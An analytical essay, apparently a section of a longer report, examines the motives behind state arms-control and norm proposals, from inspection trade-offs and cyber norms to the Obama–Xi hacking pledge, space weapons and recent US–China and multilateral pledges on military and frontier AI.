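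States often refuse inspections, even though being able to check compliance would seem to spare a country from needing to know why its rival agreed. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) attributes these refusals to what inspections can reveal. An inspector who can confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. An agreement therefore needs monitoring that is good enough to deter cheating but does not reveal so much that the monitoring side would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement.

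A simple calculation with Coe and Vaynman's model shows how demanding the first requirement can be. Suppose that Norvia, the hypothetical state from earlier sections, has promised a rival not to build a new weapon, and that the agreement is worth 10 to Norvia. A year of secret work would cost 1 and have a 20% chance of producing the weapon, which would be worth 40, so Norvia's expected gain from cheating would be 7 before counting the possible loss of the agreement. Norvia would lose the agreement if inspectors caught it or if it finished the weapon, since the rival would then find out. The chance of that loss must be at least 70% to deter Norvia, so inspectors must have at least a 62.5% chance of detecting an unfinished project. If Norvia worked a little faster and had a 25% chance of success, inspectors would need about an 87% chance of detecting an unfinished project.

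Now suppose that any inspection this thorough would also show the rival where Norvia's other defences are weak. If the rival would then prefer to attack, Norvia has to refuse the inspection, even if it never intended to cheat. No level of inspection satisfies both sides, so they arm. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections didn't create this risk of attack, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

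The same trade-off helps to explain which limits states accepted. The Washington treaties covered large warships because spies and newspapers could follow their construction, so nobody had to admit inspectors. Aircraft and armies were harder to count, and Britain resisted the inspections that limits on them would have required. Its records show that it was hiding a shortage rather than a secret build-up. Stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and the head of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had seen the shortage, it might have stopped relying on Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany. Coe and Vaynman argue that SALT succeeded where similar talks had failed in 1964 because satellites had become good enough to count missiles.

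Iraq suffered most from this problem. After the Gulf War of 1991 it obstructed weapons inspectors, and American officials took this as evidence that it was hiding something. Iraq had suspended its banned programmes by 1996, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. The inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that guarded him. At the time, the United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Recordings of Saddam's meetings show officials discussing whether inspections would endanger the regime. Coe and Vaynman claim that the 2003 invasion would not have happened without this trade-off between proving compliance and protecting the regime. One case can't support a claim that strong, but the recordings show that a government can refuse inspectors for a reason other than cheating.

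A demand for inspections can be equally misleading. In talks on intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, which made it look as though it planned to cheat. American officials eventually realised they could not accept their own proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors visit the factories that made stealth aircraft and radar.

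After 1985, negotiators overcame opposition to inspections by asking for less. The United States proposed to inspect one missile factory, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The resulting 1987 treaty eliminated all American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) doubt that governments would grant the access to AI models, data and code that monitoring would probably require.

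### How much weight the files can bear

Internal records are the best evidence of motive in these cases, but they can take decades to become available. Brzeziński's account of Kuropatkin's proposal relies on documents that a Soviet journal published in 1932, 34 years after the event, and Maurer's book on SALT appeared fifty years after the treaty. That is too late to help the rival who had to decide whether to believe the offer. Some papers never become available. Bombing in 1940 destroyed much of the documentation on the French gun that had worried Kuropatkin, and Russia still keeps its military files on biological weapons closed.

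The gaps are also uneven. Historians can follow arguments between American officials almost week by week, but Coe and Vaynman note that internal Soviet discussions of the early Cold War are much harder to find. American policy can therefore look more calculating than Soviet policy simply because more of the calculation is on record. Governments and editors may also choose what to release. The Soviet state published the tsar's papers and did not want to flatter him, whereas *Reasons and prerequisites for the Russian initiative* (Nikolaev and Pavlova, 2025), a recent Russian article, credits the tsar's initiative with a special part in creating modern international law.

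Even private memos may not reveal officials' real motives, because officials write them to persuade colleagues and choose arguments the reader will like. Kuropatkin had to justify his proposal to a government short of money, so he naturally stressed the cost. Kissinger was writing for a president who had promised superiority. An official who wanted arms limits out of fear of war might have used the same words to persuade a more competitive superior. The files are more convincing when they show officials changing their position as their circumstances change, as Laird and Packard did twice within two years.

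Finally, historians tend to study dramatic conferences and famous treaties, which may not be typical. A government that considered a self-serving proposal and dropped it before telling anyone may have left only a memo that nobody has looked for. The archives can therefore establish that states have used arms control against their rivals, but counting the well-known cases would be a poor way to estimate how often.

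## Cyber norms and the gap between what states signed and what they did

Cyber diplomacy began in the late 1990s, and most of its rules are norms rather than treaties. Most of the private papers are still secret, so researchers who want to know why a state proposed a rule have to work from public records. They compare successive drafts to see what the sponsor was willing to give up, look at who voted for or co-sponsored a text, and check how states behaved after agreeing to it.

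### Russia's resolution of 1998

In 1998 Russia introduced a UN resolution expressing concern that states could use information technology to threaten international stability. It invited governments to submit views on definitions and "international principles", which could have been first steps towards a cyber arms control treaty. Tim Maurer (2011), a cyber policy researcher, traced the resolution's history through 2010. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote until 2005, when the United States cast the only vote against it. The United States opposed it every year until 2008, then co-sponsored the 2010 version. By then the resolution no longer included the request for definitions, and "international concepts" and "possible measures" had replaced the principles.

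A cyber treaty would have restricted the United States most, because it led the world in cyber technology. Experts at Russia's defence ministry said this was why the Americans didn't want one. Ronald Deibert, a political scientist in Toronto, said most observers saw the Russian proposal as an attempt to constrain American superiority and dismissed it as disingenuous. He tended to agree. American officials worried that Russia and China would get around a treaty through third parties, and that governments would use it to justify censorship. But Richard Clarke, who had rejected the Russian proposal as a White House official, later wrote that it might be time to reconsider.

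Russia may have acted out of both self-interest and fear. Christopher Ford of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, was suspicious of Russia's wish to control what the media publish, but accepted that Russia really feared a cyber arms race with the United States.

The American vote may have changed for reasons other than the edits. President Obama had taken office in 2009 and was trying to improve relations with both Russia and the UN, so a different administration might have accepted the old wording or refused the new one. This makes it harder to infer from the edits that Russia wanted American support more than it wanted a treaty. Lists of co-sponsors are also hard to interpret. Russia was the sole sponsor until the United States voted no, and the next year China and seven other countries joined it. Some may have joined because they cared about cyber weapons, and others to side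 with Russia against the Americans.

### The codes of conduct

In 2011 Russia tried a broader text with China, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. *Letter dated 12 September 2011* (Li, Churkin and colleagues, 2011) proposed a voluntary code of conduct. States that subscribed would promise not to use networks for hostile acts or spread "information weapons", and to help curb information that incited secession or undermined another country's stability or its "spiritual and cultural environment". They would also try to stop other states from using their "core technologies" to threaten subscribers. People would be free to search for and share information, provided they complied with national law.

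The promise about hostile acts applied to everyone, including the sponsors, but the code provided no way to verify compliance. The other clauses affected states less evenly. The United States was home to many of the largest technology companies and supported dissidents' use of the internet, so it stood to lose from the clauses on technology and stability. The code would not have affected censorship within the sponsors' own borders. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *China, Russia and Other Countries Submit the Document of International Code* (2011), presented the code as a way to reach consensus on rules for all countries.

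The sponsors, now joined by Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, submitted a revised code in January 2015. *An Analysis of the International Code of Conduct for Information Security* (McKune, 2015) compares the two versions. The new one cited an international human rights treaty where the old one had cited national law, which made it harder to criticise. But it emphasised the restrictions that the treaty permits and left out the right to privacy. *Will China and Russia's Updated Code of Conduct Get More Traction* (Grigsby, 2015) describes similar selectiveness in the sponsors' use of a UN expert report. They quoted its statement that states could develop more norms, but not its statement that existing international law already applied.

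Grigsby found nothing in the revision that would please Western governments, and inferred that the sponsors were trying to attract developing and middle-income countries. These countries wanted the internet's economic benefits but feared its disruptive power. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance had also made complaints about American dominance more persuasive. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't establish whether the sponsors believed in the code themselves.

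There is better evidence that the code helped China's reputation. According to McKune, Chinese officials frequently mentioned it when other countries accused China of hacking, as though it proved their good faith. The code was voluntary and the sponsors already controlled information in the way it allowed, so they gave up very little by proposing it.

### The voluntary norms of 2015

The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) lists eleven voluntary norms that experts from 20 states, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed on in June 2015. Under these norms, a state should not knowingly let others use its territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts, attack another country's emergency response teams, or intentionally damage critical infrastructure in breach of international law. States should also respect human rights online, including privacy,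 which the code's sponsors had omitted.

These norms would restrict sabotage by any of the large powers. None of them mentions espionage, which all of those powers practise, and the experts specified that norms do not prohibit anything that international law otherwise allows. They also wrote that norms "allow the international community to assess the activities and intentions of States". The claim about intentions is optimistic, but observers can at least compare states' conduct with a shared standard.

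An apparent breach came within six months, when hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015. American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack nearly five years later, in 2020. Russia has denied responsibility, but if the prosecutors are right, it broke a norm that its own expert had just accepted. The norm's wording also leaves a gap for code that has been planted but has not yet damaged anything. The New York Times reported in 2019 that the United States had placed code inside Russia's power grid, and American agencies have since accused Chinese hackers of hiding in American infrastructure, which China denies.

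### Two cybercrime conventions

The Council of Europe adopted the Budapest Convention, a treaty against cybercrime, in 2001. Its members must outlaw a list of computer offenses, as Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime* explains. They also help one another investigate. Russia refused to join, objecting that the convention let foreign police search computers inside Russia. The article at issue lets investigators obtain data stored abroad if someone with the authority to disclose it agrees. So the convention limits a government's control over data on its territory but does not restrict its intelligence agencies.

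Russia campaigned for a UN alternative, and in 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to start negotiating one. Most Western governments were opposed. The convention that the General Assembly adopted in December 2024 also does not restrict intelligence agencies. It requires states to share electronic evidence of serious crimes, meaning those with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Critics worry that a government with harsh laws on speech could use it to pursue dissidents abroad. Supporters can reply that a state may refuse a request if it has good reason to think the purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions.

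Both friends and rivals of Russia signed the cybercrime convention. According to the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, 72 states signed in Hanoi in October 2025, including Cuba, Iran and North Korea as well as adversaries of Russia and China. The United States did not sign but left open the possibility. The Dutch government's treaty record, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, shows that Australia, Austria and Belgium signed on the first day, and India and Norway in September 2026.

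Signing does not bind a state to the whole treaty, and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime says 40 states must become parties before it takes effect. The older convention is still gaining parties and had 82 in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Russia's opponents had five years to change the text, so what Russia wanted in 2019 is a poor guide to what the final treaty does.

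### A permanent forum

The UN also has a new permanent forum for the wider debate, which a working group agreed to create in July 2025 after four years of talks (Meyer, 2026, in *Global Cyber Security*). At an organisational meeting in March 2026, Russia and Iran asked to change the agenda to match the agreed mandate more precisely, while other delegations supported the chair's version. Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* records that the meeting ended without agreement. Global Partners Digital (2026), a digital rights organisation, warned that progress would be slow if consensus required every state to agree.

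The UN Global Mechanism held its first full session in July. According to *Substantive Work of the UN Global Mechanism Has Commenced* (2026), by the Russian information security association NAIIS, Russia's delegation emphasised the need for legally binding agreements. Russia had been asking for such rules for 28 years. This persistence suggests that it would like a treaty on its own terms, but asking for one takes little effort and is weak evidence that Russia would obey it.

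### The Obama–Xi pledge

The best-documented test of a cyber commitment began with American pressure on China. In 2013 the security company Mandiant publicly accused a Chinese military unit of stealing corporate secrets. The United States indicted five of the unit's officers in May 2014, and in April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions against hackers. That August, a month before President Xi Jinping was due in Washington, The Washington Post reported that officials were preparing a list of Chinese targets for sanctions. Pacific Forum (2016), a foreign policy institute, interpreted the leak as an attempt to force China to act before the visit.

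Xi sent an envoy, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington for four days of talks in September. Fortune (2015) cited reports that the talks included an all-night meeting, after which American officials put off sanctions to avoid spoiling Xi's visit. Obama kept up the threat in public, telling business leaders that the United States was prepared to take "countervailing actions" (Fortune, *Obama warns China on hacking*, 2015).

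The two presidents announced their agreement on 25 September. According to the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of intellectual property through computer networks "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The two governments also agreed to set up a hotline and hold talks on cybercrime twice a year.

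Almost all of the burden of the Obama-Xi cyber agreement fell on China. Obama said the United States did not steal secrets for commercial gain, so by its own account it gave up nothing. The Diplomat's *Did the Obama-Xi Cyber Agreement Work?* (2018) points out that the careful wording exempted many kinds of espionage that the United States wanted to continue. China got a summit without new sanctions, but the threat of sanctions remained and constrained China to some extent. In the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama said the question was now "are words followed by actions", and that he could impose sanctions for past or future thefts.

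### What happened to the intrusions

FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) is the main source of figures. The security company examined 262 break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016 by 72 groups that it believed were Chinese or supported Chinese interests. Of these break-ins, 182 affected networks in the United States. The Hill's *China's anti-hacking pledge put to the test* reports that break-ins fell from more than 60 in February 2013 to a handful in April 2016. NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in the US* puts the fall at 90% in two years, with the steepest drop in the summer before the summit.

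The decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. Researchers have suggested several reasons, which could all be partly right.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| China meant its promise | It made similar promises to Britain, Germany and the G20 group of large economies. | Much of the fall came before it promised anything. |
| American pressure worked | The fall began around the time of the indictments and was steepest when sanctions seemed likely. | Xi was reforming the armed forces in the same period. |
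| Xi brought hackers under control | He centralised military cyber operations and punished officials who used state resources for private gain. | The main military reorganisation came in December 2015, after the steepest fall. |
| Hackers became harder to detect | At least one group replaced its tools after a report exposed them. | American intelligence officials, who had other sources, also privately reported a decline. |

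FireEye concluded that the agreement was only one part of a larger change. Its chief executive, Kevin Mandia, told Fortune (2016) that exposure, the indictments and the threat of sanctions had all contributed. Mandia had carried out the exposure, which may have inclined him to think it mattered. FireEye's monthly totals also combine commercial theft with ordinary spying, so they can't be used to tell whether commercial theft fell much further than ordinary spying, which would have been good evidence that the pledge worked.

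FireEye's counts also leave out the intrusions it missed. Suppose Chinese groups broke into 100 networks a month in 2013 and FireEye detected 60 of them. If it detected 6 a month three years later, there might have been 10 intrusions a month, with FireEye still catching 60%, or 60 intrusions, with FireEye catching only 10%. The first would be a major success for diplomacy, while the second would be a modest fall combined with much better concealment. The Cipher Brief's *Why Beijing Is Curbing Industrial Spying on the West* adds that China kept its hackers and could resume spying at any time with greater stealth. Gorbachev's withdrawal of tanks was far more visible and harder to reverse.

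Attribution is another weakness. FireEye admits that it never finds a "smoking gun" and relies on clues such as the language settings in malware, the hours when hackers work and the organisations they target. Attackers can fake some of these. FireEye also doubted that the Chinese government controlled all 72 groups equally, since hackers in China include contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals. Theft by these criminals would not break the pledge unless the government knowingly supported it.

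Even a theft by the state might not break the pledge, which depends on intent. After the summit, FireEye saw a group collecting files on navigation software from an American technology company. The files could have helped the Chinese armed forces, Chinese companies or both, and nobody outside China could see who received them. CNAS (2018), an American security think tank, therefore found fairly limited evidence of obvious violations, although it believed Chinese hackers were still a serious threat to important targets.

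American officials became less forgiving. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded that China was still supporting theft from American companies' networks. That December the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with hacking dozens of companies in association with China's Ministry of State Security, and the deputy attorney general said the hacking violated China's promise. Prosecutors accused the men of reaching their victims less directly, by breaking into firms that managed other companies' computers. Segal, of the Council on Foreign Relations, also saw evidence three years after the agreement that China had adapted its methods.

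China denied the charges, and the trade office was not neutral, since its findings provided the legal basis for tariffs on Chinese goods. Still, the charges make it hard to believe that China simply kept its word. Most likely, American pressure and Xi's reforms reduced the more conspicuous theft for a few years, while some of the rest continued out of sight. The pledge probably helped a little by giving China a dignified way to respond to a threat.

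### Weapons in space

Russia, China and the United States have also proposed competing rules for space. In February 2008 Russia and China presented a draft treaty that would ban placing weapons in orbit and using force against satellites. They revised it in 2014. Neither version banned building or testing ground-launched missiles that can destroy satellites, and China had tested one in January 2007. The United States objected to this omission and to the lack of any way to verify compliance.

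The treaty would have placed few limits on its sponsors, Russia and China, because they could have kept their ground-based missiles. The United States would have lost the option of putting missile interceptors in orbit, which American planners had considered since the 1980s and which President Trump made part of a new missile defence plan in 2025. But Russia and China had a defensive reason to object to interceptors, because these might one day stop their nuclear missiles and leave them unable to retaliate. The treaty could also have limited Russia, which American officials accused in 2020 of testing an anti-satellite weapon in orbit. Russia denied the accusation.

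In April 2022, the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. Russia had destroyed one of its own satellites five months earlier, scattering more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. The United States gave up little by making the promise, since it had shown in 2008 that it could shoot down a satellite and it depended on satellites more than any other country. It could also keep its missiles and test them against an empty point in space. That December, 155 countries voted for a UN resolution calling on all states to make the same promise. Russia and China were among the nine that voted against it, and both complained that it did not restrict the weapons themselves.

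Each side had therefore offered to give up what it needed least, which is consistent with John Maurer's advice to American arms control negotiators. The American promise was narrower than the draft treaty but much easier to check, because several countries and private companies track debris in orbit and would notice a destroyed satellite.

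## State pledges on military and frontier AI

Governments have promised very little about AI that outsiders can check. Most of their texts are declarations that don't provide for inspections, so the most useful evidence is what each promise would have required the proposing state to give up, and which states refused to sign. The record is longest for AI weapons, which diplomats have discussed since 2014.

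### China's offer of 2018

An autonomous weapon chooses and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. The main talks on such weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

In April 2018 the Chinese delegation called for a short protocol to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, and specified that the ban would not cover their development. In a position paper that month, China listed five features of the weapons it meant. They would be lethal, act without human control for an entire mission, be impossible to stop once started, kill regardless of conditions or target, and learn in ways that exceeded human expectations.

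Armies have little use for weapons they cannot recall, and the laws of war already forbid attacks that do not distinguish soldiers from civilians. A drone that hunted tanks by itself but obeyed an order to return would have fallen outside the ban's definition. China could therefore have kept almost any weapon it was likely to build, and for the same reason the ban would not have burdened the United States much. China stood to gain legitimacy from supporting a ban. Campaigners listed it as the only permanent member of the Security Council in favor of banning such weapons, with a note that it supported banning only their use.

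China could fairly defend its 2018 offer by pointing out that arms control often begins with a ban on use. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, and treaties against making them followed only in 1972 and 1993. China could also fairly argue that inspectors would struggle to tell research on autonomous weapons from research on self-driving cars. But it had not moved beyond the 2018 offer by 2022, when it proposed a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and described them by much the same five features.

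### The American declaration of 2023

The United States released its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and a revised version that November. Nearly 60 states eventually endorsed it. They agreed to test military AI, train the people who use it, have senior officials oversee the riskiest applications and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding and does not ban any weapon.

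The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, updated in January 2023, already required much of what is in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The declaration therefore required almost no change from the United States, and it gave American officials a standard by which to judge other countries. China and Russia did not endorse it. Endorsing it would have hurt mainly their prestige, because they would have been accepting rules that a rival had written.

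The February version included a promise to keep human control over all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons, but the November version did not. The United States had already made the same promise by itself in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so the deletion did not free it from any commitment. The promise was probably cut because a shorter text was easier for other governments to endorse, though the drafts alone are not enough to confirm this.

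American officials could argue in their defence that common testing practices prevent accidents, no matter who writes them down first. The endorsing states met in Maryland in March 2024 to compare their work. Regular meetings take modest, continuing effort, and a government that wanted only the announcement would have had little reason to hold them.

### Who declined to sign in 2026

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on responsible military AI. At the first, in The Hague in 2023, both the United States and China endorsed a short call to action. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 states, including the United States but not China, endorsed a longer "blueprint", which restored the sentence on human control of nuclear weapons. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present signed a list of 20 principles. Britain, France,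 Germany and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China declined.

The principles were again non-binding and included human responsibility, clear chains of command and testing. The United States had accepted similar language in Seoul and had written some itself. In the 17 months since, its government had probably changed more than its military needs, so the refusal is better evidence of the Trump administration's dislike of multilateral declarations than of any plan for particular weapons. Some delegates blamed tension between the United States and Europe for other countries' hesitation.

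The list of signatories at A Coruña does not show that the 50 states that declined are more dangerous than the 35 that signed. Refusing a pledge that requires nothing of its signatories can even be the more honest choice, since the state forgoes easy praise. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want limits but fear falling behind rivals that ignore them.

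### The weapons talks in Geneva

A treaty would constrain states more than a declaration does, and the large military powers have resisted one. In November 2025, 156 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution urging progress on autonomous weapons. The United States and Russia were among the five that voted against it, and China abstained. The United States had voted for a similar resolution a year earlier.

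The CCW's members met from 16 to 20 November 2026 to discuss what Travers (2026), in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, called a possible basis for a future instrument. Midway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and, as the meeting ended in the early hours of Saturday, refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report.

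The members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026), experts will keep drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. Løvold warns that states could delay again when they decide on that recommendation. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against AI risks, called the outcome "an empty agreement". Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from the United States as well as Russia.

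The United States and Russia have long argued that existing humanitarian law is enough to govern autonomous weapons. American officials have added that precise autonomous weapons might spare civilians. These arguments could be sincere, but they also suit two countries that are investing heavily in such weapons. Russia is also fighting a war in Ukraine in which drones cause a large share of the deaths.

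The supporters' motives are no easier to determine. Many of the 98 states have no advanced autonomous weapons to give up, and a treaty would restrict stronger neighbours more than them. The consensus rule also lets states that do have such weapons support a treaty they expect another state to block. Suppose backing a treaty earns Norvia, the hypothetical state from earlier sections, goodwill worth 1, but Norvia would lose 20 by obeying it. If Norvia expects Russia to block the treaty and puts the chance of adoption at 2%, its expected loss from supporting it is only 0.4, so it should do so even if it doesn't want the treaty adopted. Above a 5% chance, the expected loss would exceed the goodwill and Norvia would stop supporting the treaty. Declarations of support will therefore be more informative if a treaty ever comes close to adoption, for instance in a forum where no single state has a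 veto.

### Rival sponsors of global AI rules

China and the United States have also competed to sponsor the rules for civilian AI. President Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, the day after the United States tightened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. In it, China called for testing according to risk, human control of AI and a larger voice for developing countries. China also opposed exclusive groups and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI technology.

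The last of these points would have restricted the United States much more than China, since American export controls were the obvious target. The safety provisions required little of China, which had just introduced its own rules for generative AI. But a country under export controls would object to them whatever its views on safety, so China's objection does not mean the rest of the text is insincere.

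In a speech in July 2025, the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Hosting such a body would cost China money it could not recover, but that expense is not a reliable signal of concern for safety. The host also gains influence over staff, agendas and technical standards, so a state that wanted only influence would pay too. The United States was open about its own rivalry with China. In an action plan published three days before Li's speech, the Trump administration told officials to counter Chinese influence in international bodies.

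Two UN resolutions from 2024 less clearly show states using AI commitments against rivals. The General Assembly adopted an American text on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI in March and a Chinese text on helping poorer countries build AI capacity in July, both without a vote. The Chinese text called for a non-discriminatory business environment, which again suggests a concern with export controls. But each country co-sponsored the other's resolution. Neither text was binding and both left out military uses, so co-sponsorship required little of either government. It does show that each preferred sharing the credit to opposing a popular text, and that they could agree on wording when little was at stake.

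By 2026 the United States and China were further apart on global governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, as Xinhua reports in *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Each position suits the country that holds it, because the United States leads in frontier AI and has the most to lose from global limits, while China can expect many developing countries to support it at the UN. Russia's requests for a cyber treaty came from a similar position.

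### The Paris Call and its absentees

France offered a third venue for such pledges with the Paris Call of 9 November 2026. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed it. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, outside testing "where appropriate", and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

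France had less to lose from a common framework than either of the absent powers. Its leading AI company, Mistral, is far smaller than the American laboratories, and the framework would give French officials a say in how OpenAI and Anthropic test their models. French officials could reply that a medium-sized country faces the same dangers and has few other ways to influence those dangers. The words "where appropriate" let each signatory decide when to admit outside testers, so a company could have signed even if it had something to hide.

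The absences are just as hard to interpret. Google and Meta had both accepted the Seoul commitments of 2024, so not signing in Paris does not mean that they reject safety testing in principle. China had signed a broader declaration, mainly about inclusion and sustainability, at a French summit in February 2025, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. China may be willing to sign when development is the main theme and hesitant when outside testing is involved, but two declarations are too few to establish a pattern. Absentees can also change their minds. The United States stayed out of France's 2018 call on cybersecurity and joined three years later, under another president.

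### One sentence on nuclear weapons

Promises between two rivals are easier to interpret than global declarations, because each side has only one other party to satisfy. At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also spoke of developing military AI prudently. Both governments published the nuclear statement in nearly the same words.

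The pledge committed the United States to nothing beyond its 2022 policy. China conceded slightly more, since it had not made such a clear statement before and American officials had been publicly asking for one since May. But no government is known to want software to start a nuclear war, and even a hostile state would probably prefer to make that decision itself.

The two presidents left open the harder questions of whether AI could detect incoming missiles, choose targets or recommend a launch. A leader with six minutes to approve a computer's recommendation would formally be in control, but might not have enough time to judge it. The presidents also provided no way to check compliance, which would require each country to inspect the other's most secret command systems.

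The Lima statement had little visible follow-up before Biden left office. American and Chinese officials had held only one round of talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. China had suspended broader arms control talks that July in protest at American weapons sales to Taiwan, but the two governments were still able to agree on a sentence in Lima.

### The incident channel of September 2026

Xi visited Washington in September 2026, after prominent figures had spent weeks calling for stricter AI regulation. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) summed up the meeting as Xi urging safeguards and Trump resisting curbs. The two still agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to set up a way to tell each other about accidents.

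*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com news report, gives both governments' texts. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and the State Council expected it "in November 2026".

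The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the new term "super intelligence", as Stan reports, but China did not use it in its own announcement. Trump uses the term for AI in general, so the difference probably has no practical effect, but it is a small reason to be cautious about relying on one side's account.

The larger gap is the channel's unclear purpose. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, but the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. Incidents might include an AI agent breaking into a foreign company's network, the theft of a model, or a military system firing by mistake. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements do not reveal who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

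Some of the surrounding arrangements are more substantial. China and the US agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, interpreted the emphasis on working-level contacts as an effort to make stability outlast the warmth between the two leaders. But the first round of the AI dialogue had taken place within the two countries' trade negotiations, as China's commerce ministry disclosed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That may only mean that the trade negotiators already had a working relationship, but it could also tempt either side to trade safety measures for lower tariffs.

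### What changed in Shenzhen

On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which covers his speech, also reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

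Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they favoured at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story.

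Later in the same interview, Bessent said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The earlier promise would cover a drone's decision to fire at a truck, whereas this one would cover an invasion, which no government would leave to software anyway. Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, published by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reported Xi's general call to keep AI under human control but no agreement on military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

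The Lima statement was narrower, but both governments had published it, so either could cite it against the other. If China ignored Bessent's version, the United States would have no Chinese text to cite. While Bessent was praising human involvement, American diplomats in Geneva were opposing a mandate to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. The two positions are compatible if the United States wants an understanding with its strongest rival but no treaty with everyone else, or if it supports the principle only while it is vague.

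By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the incident channel was working or that a separate round of the AI dialogue had taken place in November.

### Competition for influence or small steps towards trust

These pledges can be read mainly as a contest for influence. Each government proposes rules that it already follows, promotes the forum where it is strongest and publishes its own version of what the two governments agreed. The United States announced tighter restrictions on China's access to AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

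On the other reading, the pledges are small because large ones are still impossible. Under Kydd's model, states should start with a modest first round when trust is low, and the incident channel is one. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. CSET points to the direct line that the United States and the Soviet Union set up after the Cuban missile crisis. That line coexisted with decades of Cold War rivalry, so chip restrictions do not show that the incident channel is a sham.

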